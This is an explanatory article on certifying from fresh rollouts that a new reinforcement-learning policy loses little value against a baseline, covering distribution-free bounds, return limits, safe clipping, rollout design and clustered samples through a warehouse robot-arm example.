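# Certifying from fresh rollouts that a deployed policy loses little value against a baseline

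## What the certificate claims

In reinforcement learning and control engineering, a policy is a fixed rule, possibly a randomised one, that chooses actions from what a system has observed so far. Organisations often replace a policy with a newly trained version or a smaller model that can do the same job for less money. A certificate of small value loss helps them decide whether to switch. It is a statistical guarantee that sets an upper limit, at a confidence level chosen beforehand, on how much worse the new policy performs on average than the old one. Evaluators calculate this limit by running both policies on new episodes. They don't need to know how either policy works inside or assume that the results follow a bell curve or any other shape.

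In an invented example, a warehouse robot arm lifts items out of bins and drops them into shipping boxes. The warehouse's current, trusted controller sends camera images to a large model in the cloud and costs about 20 cents per item. An engineer has trained a small network that runs on the arm itself and costs almost nothing. The trusted controller is the baseline policy, and the small network is the deployed policy, whether or not it has gone live yet.

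An episode is one complete attempt, from the order coming in until the item lands in the box or 60 seconds run out. Running a policy through one episode gives a rollout. The return, G, is the total reward collected in one rollout, either discounted (later rewards count for less) or not. Here G is 1 if the item lands in the box in time and 0 otherwise. The value of a policy, V, is its expected return over a stated distribution of episodes. Here V is the probability of success on an order drawn from the warehouse's usual mix.

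The value loss is L = V_b − V_d, the baseline's value minus the deployed policy's. If the baseline succeeds on 92% of orders and the deployed policy on 90%, then L is 0.02, or two extra failures per hundred orders. A negative L means the deployed policy is better. V_b and V_d are averages over every order that might come in, so a finite batch of rollouts can only estimate them.

### The guarantee

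From the rollouts the evaluator computes a number U, the loss bound, by a recipe chosen beforehand. The recipe has to satisfy

P(L ≤ U) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is the failure probability, 0.05 in the running example. L is a fixed number in this inequality, though an unknown one. U is the part that varies: another batch of orders would have given another U. The probability is over the draw of rollouts, which takes in the orders that happen to come up, the way items slip in the gripper and any random choices the policies make. A recipe is distribution-free if the inequality holds for every return distribution within known limits, at any finite number of rollouts.

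The certificate also requires a tolerance ε, the largest acceptable value loss, fixed before seeing data. If U ≤ ε, the evaluator issues the certificate, which reports this result and the assumptions behind it. A certificate is false if L > ε but U ≤ ε. This requires U < L, which happens with probability at most δ. A network that loses more than the tolerance therefore receives a certificate at most one time in twenty.

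A recipe that always reports U = 1 satisfies the inequality for success-or-failure returns but never certifies anything. Getting a small U from a practical number of rollouts is harder.

Most textbook intervals are not distribution-free. They assume the average of many returns is close to normally distributed, so their stated confidence is only approximate. Hong, Lim and Bae (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, simulated carefully built intervals of this kind on strongly dependent data. With 50 independent clusters of observations, intervals designed to contain the true figure 95% of the time did so between 91.2% and 94.7% of the time, depending on the setting, and coverage generally moved closer to 95% with more clusters. A miss rate of up to 8.8% instead of the stated 5% may be good enough for many purposes.

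### What the 5% refers to

With δ = 0.05, a network that loses more than 0.05 in value has at most a 5% chance of being certified. The share of certified networks that are bad can be much higher. Suppose a company puts 1,000 different networks through the procedure, and 900 of them lose more than 0.05. Up to 5% of those, or 45 networks, may get a false certificate. If 45 do, and 80 of the 100 good networks get a true one, then 45 of the 125 certificates, or 36%, are false, even though the procedure has met its 5% bound.

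*Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives the general limit for a related problem, when an agent may act on the forecasts of a learned simulator. If a test wrongly accepts with overall probability at most q, and accepts a share p of all candidates, then the error rate among accepted candidates can be as high as q/p. With the numbers above, that ceiling is 0.05/0.125, or 40%. False certificates are rare when bad candidates are rare, so to calculate the probability that a particular network is bad, the company would need to know how many bad networks its engineers submit for testing. Rollouts of a single network can't provide that number.

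### No certificate, no verdict

If U is above ε, the policy gets no certificate, but as Zhu and colleagues warn about their own test, "failure to certify does not imply harm". Often there are too few rollouts. For example, two identical policies have L = 0, but with 100 paired rollouts (each pair runs both policies once on the same order) and no observed difference, Hoeffding's inequality, the standard distribution-free tool, gives a U of about 0.24. Showing harm would require a separate lower bound on L that is above the tolerance. In a wide range of cases, neither certification nor harm is established, and Zhu and colleagues send promising candidates in that range back for more evidence.

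The opposite mistake is to skip U and compare averages. Suppose the baseline succeeds on 92 of 100 orders and the network on 90 of another 100. The observed difference is 0.02, well under 0.05. But if the true success rates were 92% and 84%, a true loss of 0.08, about one experiment in nine would still produce a difference of 0.02 or less. More rollouts don't fully fix the rule "accept if the observed difference is at most 0.05", because a network whose true loss is just above 0.05 passes about half the time at any sample size.

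Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, measured the harm from relying on point estimates in a related problem. A classifier acts alone when its confidence clears a threshold, and the operator promises a certain accuracy on those cases. Across 190 evaluations, accuracy fell below the promised level in 147 when the threshold was picked by point estimate, and in none when it was picked by Learn then Test, a procedure with a finite-sample guarantee. Brom labels this result exploratory, meaning that the analysis was not preregistered, but that is unlikely to explain the gap.

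A significance test doesn't fix the comparison of averages. For 92 against 90 successes, the usual test finds no significant difference, but the usual 95% interval for L runs from about −0.06 to 0.10, which includes both zero and a loss of twice the tolerance. The problem is worse with less data. At 9 successes out of 10 against 6 out of 10, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.30, so even a drop of thirty points counts as "not significant". An evaluator who wanted to approve the network would only need to run a small test. Brom reports such results as "no difference detected" and never treats them as evidence that two methods are alike.

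### A non-inferiority test, and where the tolerance comes from

The right test here is a non-inferiority test. Its null hypothesis is that the network loses more than ε against the baseline, and this stands unless the evaluator can reject it with data. The burden of proof is therefore on the network, so scarce data keep the baseline in place rather than favouring "no difference", as they would in an ordinary test. Hong and colleagues recommend the test when a candidate is cheaper, simpler or easier to interpret than the reference model, and so doesn't need to be better, only not meaningfully worse.

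Drug regulators have the most experience with non-inferiority testing. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft whose consultation ran until 31 May 2026, allows a 2.5% chance of a false conclusion, half the δ of the running example. It also warns that a badly run trial blurs the difference between two treatments, which raises the risk of a false success in a non-inferiority test, though not in a superiority test. The same problem applies to robot arms. If a jammed conveyor spoils a third of the rollouts for both controllers, the controllers will look more alike than they are.

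The agency wants the tolerance, which it calls the margin, fixed before the trial, because it is hard to show afterwards that the data did not influence a late change. The guarantee P(L ≤ U) ≥ 1 − δ doesn't involve the tolerance ε, so it still holds after a late change, and an evaluator who finds U = 0.08 can honestly report that bound. But if evaluators can always raise ε to U, they can certify any policy, and the tolerance no longer limits harm.

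The tolerance should be based on what the loss would cost. In the warehouse, a failed pick costs about 2 dollars because a worker has to fix it. The network saves 20 cents per item, so the switch breaks even at a loss of 0.10. With a tolerance of 0.05, the warehouse keeps at least half the saving whenever the certificate is true. The draft guideline does not allow assumed advantages to justify a wider margin, so the 20 cents should be a measured saving. It also does not allow the margin to be widened to suit the largest feasible trial. If that trial is too small for the justified margin, the sponsor should acknowledge that it cannot show what it was meant to show. Brom comes close to this practice by using a margin of two percentage points that reflects the resolution of the measurement, but says so openly and recommends a smaller margin where a wrong action has serious consequences.

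Critics think non-inferiority testing is less rigorous than it looks. In slides for a 2026 conference session, Patrick Phillips presents the case for banning non-inferiority trials, arguing that patients want better treatments, not slightly worse ones, and that the margin is a negotiated compromise, in practice the largest loss that funders, reviewers and regulators will accept. The European Medicines Agency acknowledges in its older *Guideline on the choice of the non-inferiority margin* that no rule can cover every clinical situation. The objection is weaker in the warehouse, where failures have a price and the firm that saves the money also pays for them. It is much stronger where the operator keeps the savings and someone else bears the failures. Statistics cannot fix that, and even in medicine a trial that meets its margin does not settle the approval decision.

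### Claims that look similar

Several other guarantees in the literature also go by "certificate" or "safe", and they bound different things or rest on different evidence.

| Claim | What it bounds | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Small value loss | V_b − V_d | Fresh rollouts of both policies |
| Near-optimality | V_opt − V_d, where V_opt is the best achievable value | Data gathered while learning, plus structural assumptions about the environment |
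| Model-based improvement | V_d − V_b in every environment the model allows | A model and trusted limits on its error |
| Threshold | V_d alone, against a fixed number | Rollouts of the deployed policy |

*Policy Certificates* (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2019) certifies near-optimality. Before each episode of learning, its algorithms output an interval for the current policy's expected return and a limit on its distance from the best possible policy. The algorithms already maintain an optimistic upper bound on the best achievable value, and the same data yield a pessimistic bound for the current policy, so the difference between the two limits the shortfall. Since no baseline beats the optimum, a small distance from the optimum implies a small loss against the baseline, but a small loss against the baseline does not imply near-optimality. If the best possible controller succeeds on 99% of orders,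 the network at 90% is 0.09 short of it, and a tolerance of 0.05 would rule it out even though it trails the baseline by only 0.02. The guarantee also needs structure, such as a finite list of states. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) puts the number of episodes needed to learn a near-optimal policy in such an environment at roughly the number of states, times the number of actions, times the cube of the episode length, divided by ε². The number of rollouts needed to compare two finished policies does not depend on the number of states.

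Model-based guarantees compare a policy with a baseline. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) starts from a model built on old data, with limits on how wrong its transition probabilities can be, and looks for the policy with the largest worst-case gain over the baseline across the environments those limits allow. It evaluates both policies in the same environment, whereas the usual test compares the new policy's lowest possible value with the baseline's highest. If the model is rough enough, the baseline fails the usual test against itself. With rollouts too, bounding the difference directly can give a tighter guarantee than bounding each policy's value separately.

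*Bellman-Certified Rounding for Sparse Policy Deployment in MDPs* (Peng, 2026) makes the stronger assumption that the environment is finite and its transition probabilities are known. It bounds the return lost when a planned policy is simplified to change the baseline in only a few states, and certifies an improvement when the planned gain exceeds that bound. Nothing is sampled, so there is no δ. The bounds can still be very loose. On one group of test problems, the median bound was 402 times the actual loss before a refinement reduced the ratio to 2.08. All of these guarantees fail if the model's error limits are wrong. A model that is accurate in general is not enough, because Zhu and colleagues prove that an arbitrarily small error in predicted transitions can reverse the ranking of two actions.

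The threshold claim is the easiest to confuse with a certificate of small loss, since the statistics are nearly the same. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *CORE-RL* (2026) both compute high-confidence lower bounds on a single policy's performance from its rollouts. If the warehouse knows only that V_d ≥ 0.85, the loss could be as much as 0.03 if the baseline's value is 0.88, or 0.14 if it is 0.99. Using last year's figure for the baseline is risky, because the orders may have become harder or easier since. The warehouse can avoid this problem by running the baseline again on the same distribution of orders as the deployed policy.

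### What has to be on the table first

A certificate for the robot arm needs six inputs, all settled before the first rollout that counts.

1. The episode distribution: orders drawn at random from the warehouse's usual mix. The certificate is about this mix and no other.
2. The return limits, known in advance and not read off the data. Here they are 0 and 1, so the return range R, the highest possible return minus the lowest, is 1.
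3. The tolerance, ε = 0.05, with the cost argument behind it.
4. The failure probability, δ = 0.05.
5. A rollout plan, which fixes how many rollouts to run, whether to pair them and when to stop. The rollouts must be fresh, meaning that the evaluator collects them after the policy is final and that they played no part in training, tuning or selecting it. Old logs of the baseline are no substitute for running the network; estimating its value from them is off-policy evaluation, which needs assumptions of its own.
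6. A bound, the formula that turns the recorded returns into U.

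## Establishing the limits of the return

In the warehouse example the return is 0 or 1 by definition, so its limits are already known. In most tasks they are less obvious. If the warehouse scored each order in dollars and counted damage to goods and machinery, the evaluator would have to work out the worst and best possible returns before the first rollout. No number of rollouts can support a certificate without some such limits.

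### Why some limit is indispensable

Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved that useful distribution-free statements about a mean are impossible if we know only that the distribution has one. If a procedure turns data into a set of values that contains the true mean at least 95% of the time for every such distribution, then the set also contains any other given number at least 95% of the time, so it can't narrow down the mean.

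The result is just as bad for one-sided claims, which are the kind a certificate makes. As Zhu and Duchi (2026) restate it in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests*, a one-sided test that wrongly accepts at most 5% of the time also rightly accepts at most 5% of the time. An evaluator who limited false certificates to 5% for every possible return distribution would therefore certify even an excellent network at most 5% of the time. Continuing to sample doesn't help, because the theorem covers any stopping rule that eventually stops. Requiring a finite bound makes things worse. *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) explains a corollary about intervals with a finite end on one side. If a procedure always gives such an interval for even one distribution, then for some other distribution its chance of containing the true mean is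 as close to zero as you like.

The proof in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) mixes a rare, extreme value into an ordinary distribution. In the warehouse, the extreme value could be a crash. Suppose the network has a probability of 0.001 per order of swinging the arm into the conveyor. The chance that 1,000 rollouts contain no crash is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Crashes lower the network's value by 5 dollars per order if each one costs 5,000 dollars, and by 500 dollars per order if each one costs 500,000 dollars. The 1,000 crash-free returns look the same in both cases, so we can't distinguish the cases by applying any formula to those returns.

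If the crash happens only once in 20,000 orders but does twenty times as much damage, the average damage stays the same, and 1,000 rollouts miss the crash about 95% of the time. If returns have no lower bound, the crash can keep getting rarer and more damaging without limit. So for any average loss, however large, some distribution has that loss and still almost always produces a batch of rollouts without a crash.

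The textbook t-interval does especially badly here because its width is proportional to the spread of the observed returns. If 1,000 clean returns are identical, the spread is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point.

Other assumptions about the distribution can replace known limits on the return. *Can we have it all?* (2025) restricts the distribution's moments (averages of powers of the variable, such as the variance) and gets finite-sample intervals even for unbounded data. Kuchibhotla and Zheng (2020), in *Near-Optimal Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Variables*, mention limits on how heavy the tails can be as another substitute, though they assume known bounds. A limit on kurtosis, which measures how much rare extremes contribute to the spread, also works.

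Assumptions about the tails of the return, such as a bound on its kurtosis, concern events that the rollouts are likely to miss. A return that is constant except for a crash with probability 0.001 has a kurtosis of about 998, however much the crash lowers the return. An evaluator who assumes a kurtosis of at most 10 has ruled out such a crash, and 1,000 rollouts without a crash can't test that assumption. A limit on the return, by contrast, can come from the scoring rules and the physics of the task. Jain, Hickernell and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo*, similarly prefer known limits because one can be certain that they hold in more settings.

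### What perfect rollouts can prove

Once the evaluator knows the return range R, a crash that did not appear in the rollouts can lower a rollout's return by at most R. Suppose the deployed policy gets the highest possible return in all n rollouts. A different policy that gets the highest return with probability 1 − p and the lowest with probability p would produce the same result with probability (1 − p)^n. If the baseline always gets the highest return, this second policy's value loss is pR.

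A valid recipe has to allow for every p at which (1 − p)^n is above δ, since otherwise it would fail too often for that network. Solving for p gives the smallest bound that n perfect rollouts can support:

U ≥ R(1 − δ^(1/n))

At δ = 0.05, this is approximately 3R/n, or about 0.3% of R when n = 1,000. For the warehouse, where R = 1, if both policies succeed on every order, 59 rollouts of the network are the fewest that can support a certificate at a tolerance of 0.05.

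Evaluators can reach this minimum with a bound that Gaffke proposed in 2005 for the mean of bounded data. Its validity was a conjecture until Vlassis and Thomas recently proved it. *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data is inadmissible* (Ming, Ramdas and colleagues, 2026) analyses the bound, and its formula for uniformly high data gives R(1 − δ^(1/n)) when every return is the maximum possible. For success-or-failure returns, Gaffke's interval is the same as the Clopper-Pearson interval, the classical exact interval for a proportion. Ming and colleagues also show that a procedure that draws a random number can sometimes do better, but the same rollouts could then pass or fail by chance, which few people would want in a deployment decision.

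With 100 rollouts the minimum is about 0.03, so the 0.24 that Hoeffding's inequality gave for 100 identical pairs comes mostly from the formula rather than a shortage of data. But every formula depends on R. Even empirical Bernstein bounds, which narrow when the observed returns vary little, include a term proportional to it. Limits that are too wide are therefore safe but require more rollouts.

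### Working out R from the rewards

The usual starting point is a limit on the reward at each step. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees*, use this setting, with a return that adds up a fixed number of per-step costs between known limits. If every reward lies between r_min and r_max and every episode has exactly T steps, the return lies between T·r_min and T·r_max, so

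R = T(r_max − r_min)

With discounting, the reward at step t is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1 and the first step is t = 0. These weights add up to (1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ), which replaces T in the formula. Even if the episode never ends, R is at most (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ). With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 100.

These formulas can greatly overestimate the maximum return. Suppose the arm's controller acts ten times a second, so that a 60-second attempt has 600 steps, and the reward is 1 when the item lands in the box and 0 at every other step. The formula gives R = 600, but the item lands only once, so the true R is 1. With R = 600, even 1,000 perfect rollouts would leave a possible loss of 1.8, which is more than the gap of 1 between a controller that always succeeds and one that always fails. It is better to work out how large each term of the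 reward can be and how many times it can occur in one episode.

Penalties must be bounded too. If the warehouse subtracts 0.01 for every second an attempt takes, the best return is just under 1 and the worst, for an attempt that runs out of time, is −0.6, so R is 1.6. A penalty on the square of the motor current has no limit unless the current does. For a real arm, the motor's data sheet may give that limit, but a simulator with a numerical fault can produce currents that no motor could carry, so the simulator's code has to enforce a limit.

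The fixed-length formula can underestimate the range of returns when episodes vary in length. If each step earns between 1 and 2 and an episode can last from 1 to 600 steps, the return can be as low as 1 or as high as 1,200, a range of 1,199, but the formula gives 600. To correct this, the steps after an early ending can be treated as steps with reward 0, with r_min and r_max chosen so that 0 lies between them. Without discounting, the episode also needs a maximum length, because a reward limit of 1 per step does not limit the return of an episode that might never end.

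### Rollouts that stop before the episode does

The warehouse's 60-second limit is part of the task, so a rollout that stops there is complete. If an evaluator cuts a longer episode short to save time, the rollout is incomplete, because the return includes the unobserved rewards after the cut.

Discounting limits the damage. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and a cut after 1,000 steps, the missing part of the return is worth at most 0.99^1000/(1 − 0.99), or about 0.0043. In the worst case the baseline would have earned all of that and the deployed policy none of it, so the evaluator has to add 0.0043 to U. For general reward limits and a cut after T steps, the addition is

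γ^T(r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ)

It holds with certainty, so it uses up none of the failure probability.

The correction is negligible here only because 1,000 steps is a long time at this discount. Stopping a rollout at 500 steps could omit up to 0.66 of a possible return of 100, and stopping at 200 steps could omit up to 13.4. At γ = 0.999, stopping at 1,000 steps could still omit about 368 of a possible 1,000. With no discounting and no maximum length, the omitted return has no limit, so no correction can repair the bound.

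*Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* gives a general condition for infinite horizons as part of a guarantee for unseen tasks. The performance measure must be monotone, meaning that the score of any initial segment of a trajectory never exceeds the score of the whole trajectory. Discounted returns with non-negative rewards satisfy this, as does a score of 1 for ever reaching a target and 0 otherwise. The paper argues that no weaker condition is enough for arbitrary measures, because performance could otherwise drop by any amount just after the last observed step. If rewards can be negative but never fall below a known r_min, the paper restores the condition by subtracting the largest loss that could still follow. With r_min = −1 in the example above, this subtracts 0.0043 per rollout.

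For a certificate of small loss, that condition applies only to the deployed policy. The baseline needs the reverse condition, that its score from a partial rollout must never be below its full score. Suppose the warehouse dropped its time limit and counted an order as a success if the item ever landed, but the evaluator still stopped watching after 60 seconds. The evaluator would have to score an unfinished rollout as 0 for the network and 1 for the baseline. Scoring both as 0 can hide a loss if the baseline is slow and reliable.

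The paper's other remedy is to add a constant to every reward so that none is negative, on the grounds that this preserves the ranking of policies. This works if every episode lasts equally long, but it can fail badly if episodes end when the task is done. With the penalty of 0.01 per second again, a baseline that always succeeds in 10 seconds has a return of 0.9, and a network that always succeeds in 40 seconds has a return of 0.6, a loss of 0.3. Adding 0.01 for each second the attempt lasts cancels the penalty, so both returns become 1 and the loss becomes 0. To preserve the difference, the evaluator would have to keep adding the constant after each success until the 60 seconds were up.

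### Limits that turn out to be wrong

The smallest and largest returns in the data are not safe substitutes for these limits. After 1,000 rollouts without a crash, the two are equal, so R is zero and the bound allows for no uncertainty. This happens 37% of the time for the network that crashes once in 1,000 orders.

The lowest observed return helps limit how often a worse one occurs. If rollouts are independent draws from the same distribution, the chance that one more return falls below the lowest of the first n is at most 1/(n + 1), which is about 0.1% after 1,000 rollouts. But the value also depends on how much worse that return can be, and the lowest observed return doesn't limit this, however large the pilot study.

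Limits derived from the reward rules can also be wrong, usually because the software doesn't follow the rules. A sensor might count one item twice and give a reward of 2. A stuck timer might let an attempt run for 300 seconds, so that the time penalty alone is −3, below the supposed minimum of −0.6.

A single return outside the stated limits shows that the assumption was false and invalidates the certificate. Widening R just enough to include that return would again mean setting the limits from the data. The evaluator should instead find the cause, correct the limits or the code, and start over with fresh rollouts. Even 1,000 returns inside the limits are compatible with up to about 0.3% of all returns lying outside them, by the same arithmetic as for perfect rollouts.

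It is safer to guarantee the limits with a hard stop on the episode and a check on each reward term. Evaluators can also clip the returns, replacing any value beyond a limit with the limit itself, but whether this is safe depends on which policy's returns they clip and in which direction.

### Which clipping is safe

The value loss is V_b − V_d, so lowering the deployed policy's returns or raising the baseline's can only increase the apparent loss. An upper bound on this larger loss also bounds the real one. The opposite changes can make a harmful policy look harmless.

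| Operation | Effect on the apparent loss | Safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Cap the deployed policy's returns from above | Same or larger | Yes |
| Raise the baseline's low returns to a floor | Same or larger | Yes |
| Raise the deployed policy's low returns to a floor | Same or smaller | No, it can hide crashes |
| Cap the baseline's returns from above | Same or smaller | No, it can hide what the baseline does best |

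Suppose a crash has probability 0.001 per order and a return of −10,000 dollars, which lowers the network's value by 10 dollars per order. If the scoring code raises every return below −10 dollars to −10 dollars, the crash seems to cost one cent per order. The resulting certificate would be valid for the clipped return, but the warehouse pays the unclipped loss. If an insurer covers everything beyond 10,000 dollars per incident, −10,000 dollars is a real lower limit on the warehouse's return, but the insurance doesn't limit the harm to a worker standing next to the arm.

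The evaluator can therefore choose two of the four limits freely and has to justify the other two, a floor for the deployed policy and a ceiling for the baseline. The simplest choice is to cap the deployed policy's returns at the baseline's ceiling and to raise any baseline return below the deployed policy's floor to that floor. All returns then lie between one floor and one ceiling, and R is the distance between them, even if the deployed policy's real returns have no upper limit. The bound is looser when the deployed policy earns some very high returns, because the part of a return above the cap no longer counts. The evaluator should fix both clipping points before seeing the data, for the same reason as the tolerance.

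A lower bound on a mean needs only a floor, since rare high values that the sample missed could only raise the mean. Zhu and Duchi construct tests that use a floor alone, so there is no cap to choose. *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (2021) gives an upper bound on a mean that needs only a ceiling. Chen's notes set out to show that a floor cannot replace that ceiling, because non-negative data with no other restriction allow no useful upper bound on their mean. For tail risk, Pariente and Indelman likewise use an upper bound on the average cost of the worst outcomes that requires a ceiling on the cost but no floor.

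For paired rollouts, the difference D = G_b − G_d is at most the baseline's maximum possible return minus the deployed policy's minimum possible return. This is the only limit needed for an upper bound on the mean of D. The maximum is often easy to justify, since the best outcome for an order is that the item lands in the box. The minimum is harder to justify because it must hold for a new policy that may fail in ways the old one never did.

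## Designing the fresh rollouts

Every loss bound assumes that the returns are independent draws from the distribution named in the claim. This assumption holds only if the evaluator collects the rollouts properly, and no formula can correct for poor collection afterwards.

### Why freshness matters

T denotes everything that shaped the network: the logged orders it learned from, the simulator runs, and the changes the engineer made after watching earlier versions fail. T is partly random, since different orders would have produced a different network. But given T, the finished network is a fixed function from camera images to arm movements, and its value V_d is a fixed number.

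The evaluator now draws n new orders and runs the network once on each. Given T, the n returns are independent and each has expected value V_d. A bound for independent draws therefore applies, whatever T happened to be:

P(L ≤ U | T) ≥ 1 − δ

Since this holds for every possible T, it also holds on average over T, which gives P(L ≤ U) ≥ 1 − δ. The argument does not depend on what is inside the network, so a network with a million weights needs no more rollouts than a rule with a single threshold.

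Returns used to tune the network are part of T, so they are fixed given T. Suppose the engineer tries 20 grip-force settings on 100 orders each and keeps the one with the most successes. If every setting has a true success rate of 85%, the chosen one will show about 91 successes on average. Against a baseline at 92%, the loss will seem to be 0.01 when it is actually 0.07. Another 100 orders at the chosen setting would give about 85 successes.

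The orders have to be new as well as the rollouts. If the engineer tuned the network on 500 orders, running it on them again shows only how well it handles those orders.

Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, use fresh data in this way to limit the probability of very costly trajectories. Their model-free algorithm fixes a candidate policy, runs a preset number of fresh trajectories, and then either accepts the candidate or returns "unresolved". The probability in the safety guarantee is over those validation trajectories alone.

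Lu and Yi also describe a way to certify a policy without fresh data. If the environment has a finite list of states, a learner can build a confidence set for the transitions from every state and action. Those sets cover all policies at once, so the same samples can be used both to choose a policy and to certify it. This approach doesn't suit a robot arm that relies on camera images, because it has no usable list of states.

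### Fitting the score to the fresh data

Fresh rollouts can still mislead if the evaluator also uses them to decide what to measure. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Magd and Vaswani, 2026) studies goals that aren't a sum of fixed rewards, such as visiting as wide a variety of states as possible. In each round, one version of its algorithm collects a batch of fresh trajectories with the current policy and fits a model of the environment to them. It uses the model and the batch to estimate a stand-in reward, then estimates the policy's value under that reward from the same batch.

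The trajectories are independent given the policy, but their scores are dependent because the reward was fitted to the same trajectories it scores. Lin and colleagues account for this by controlling the error in the fitted reward as well as the error in the evaluation. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the average score would leave out the error in the fitted reward.

The warehouse could make this mistake if a success required an undamaged item. Suppose the evaluator looks through photos from 1,000 test orders before deciding how large a dent counts as damage. The cut-off then depends on the rollouts it scores, and a convenient choice could leave most of the network's dents uncounted. The evaluator should set the cut-off on a separate batch, so that the scoring rule is part of T and the argument for fresh returns applies again.

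### A checklist for the test

1. Freeze the whole deployed system. For the arm this means the network's weights, the camera calibration and the motor software. For a language-model agent it means the model version, prompts, stored memory, tools, software and decoding settings, such as the temperature that controls how randomly the model picks words.
2. Reset everything that could carry over from one episode to the next.
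3. Draw the scenarios at random from the distribution in the claim. The first 1,000 orders on a Monday are not a random draw from the warehouse's usual mix.
4. Count every rollout that starts, including crashes and timeouts.
5. Write down the analysis, including the scoring rule, before the first rollout.

When the policy is an agent, its harness must be frozen during the test along with the model's weights. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as a fixed language model plus a harness of prompts, code, tools and orchestration. They study agents that rewrite their own harness after failures, and warn that a rewrite can fix the failed tasks while making the agent worse at tasks it used to complete. If the agent rewrites its harness halfway through the test, the returns come from two different policies, and the certificate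 doesn't apply to either one.

A retrained network is a new policy, even if the training code is the same. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) distinguish an algorithm from the individual agents it produces. They trained 30 agents with one algorithm on a simple maze and found large differences between the best and the worst. A claim about an algorithm therefore needs many training runs, while a certificate needs only one trained network and does not apply to any other.

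If state carries over between episodes, the returns are no longer independent. In *Stateful CARS*, Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026) tested language-model agents on 15 retail customer-service tasks with a wrapper that remembers failed tool calls and blocks similar ones later. With one of the two models, the wrapper blocked calls in five tasks because of failures stored during earlier tasks. The results could therefore depend on task order, and Shihab and colleagues ran only one order. If the deployed system keeps its memory between tasks, wiping it before each one would test a different system. The evaluator can instead treat the whole stretch between two resets, such as a shift, as one episode.

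Leaving out crashed rollouts can hide most of a loss. Suppose that in 100 rollouts the network succeeds 85 times, fails 8 times and freezes 7 times. If the evaluator drops the 7 freezes as technical faults, the success rate rises from 85% to 91.4%, close to the baseline's 92%. Patterson and colleagues point out that animal researchers may exclude a rat because they know of genes that cause poor performance on a task, whereas reinforcement learning researchers have no such knowledge to justify dropping bad runs. If a recording goes missing, the evaluator can score it like an unfinished rollout, as 0 for the network or 1 for the baseline.

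The evaluator should also fix the number of episodes rather than hours, because the value in a certificate is an average per episode. If the test stops after an hour, the attempt it cuts off is more likely to be a long one, and long attempts fail more often. Patterson and colleagues prefer a fixed budget of time steps because they want to measure how quickly an agent learns.

Test data can also lose their freshness when the people developing a policy look at them. In *Luck Is Not Skill*, Sakib (2026) preregistered a training study with a timestamped protocol, but discloses that he had already inspected the final test tasks during calibration. He therefore calls them separate from training but not an untouched holdout. Warehouse engineers who adjust the network after looking at test orders have the same problem, even if no test order enters the training set.

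### Reusing old rollouts of the baseline

The network always needs new rollouts, but the baseline may have run for years, and its logs can save the warehouse 20 cents per test order. The evaluator can use them on four conditions:

- The baseline, its software and its surroundings are the same now as they were then.
- The logged orders are random draws from the distribution in the claim.
- The logs contain every attempt, scored by the present rule.
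- Nobody used these rollouts to tune the baseline or picked this batch because of its results.

One way to build U is to subtract a lower limit on V_d from an upper limit on V_b, where each limit fails at most 2.5% of the time. The baseline was fixed before the logs began, so the guarantee for V_b holds whatever anyone later does with the logs, including training the network on them. The lower limit on V_d comes from fresh rollouts. The chance that at least one limit fails is therefore at most 5%.

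If the warehouse adopts the network, the network becomes the baseline for the next candidate, and the old controller's logs are no longer relevant. Cai and colleagues likewise require new reference data after each adoption.

### What counts as one sample

Suppose an evaluator runs 20 orders 50 times each, for a total of 1,000 rollouts. If the network can't grip an item in one of the orders, all 50 rollouts of that order fail. The evaluator has drawn from the warehouse's mix of orders only 20 times, so the independent units are the 20 clusters of rollouts that share an order.

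How much the extra runs are worth depends on the correlation ρ between two runs of the same order. With K orders and m runs of each, the overall average is as precise as

Km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent rollouts. For 20 orders, 50 runs each and ρ = 0.3, this is about 64. But the evaluator doesn't know ρ, and a distribution-free bound can't assume a value for it. The safe approach is to average the runs of each order and treat the 20 averages as the sample. For a claim about new orders, it is usually better to spend the budget on 1,000 different orders with one run each.

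Clusters can be larger than a single order. A failed pick moves the other items in the bin, so later attempts in that bin depend on it. If the evaluator tests on 20 randomly chosen shifts and the lighting differs between shifts, the shifts are the clusters. Hong and colleagues define clusters the same way, assuming independence between clusters and allowing any dependence within them.

Shihab and colleagues had to deal with clustered data when they tested whether their wrapper made the agents worse, because they had six run variants on the same 15 tasks. This gave them 90 paired runs with and without the wrapper. They set a margin of 0.10 in advance and calculated an interval for the difference in reward with a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed data.

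| Unit that the bootstrap redraws | 95% interval for the difference in reward |
|---|---|
| 90 runs | −0.089 to +0.089 |
| 15 tasks, each averaged over its runs | −0.089 to +0.100 |

Shihab and colleagues concluded that the sample was too small to certify non-inferiority, although on a simple reading the wrapper passes. The observed difference was zero, clustering widened the interval by only about 6%, and the interval's lower end stayed above −0.10. Assessed individually, four of the six variants failed because their intervals were too wide for the margin. Two variants with the same configuration changed the reward by −0.133 and +0.133.

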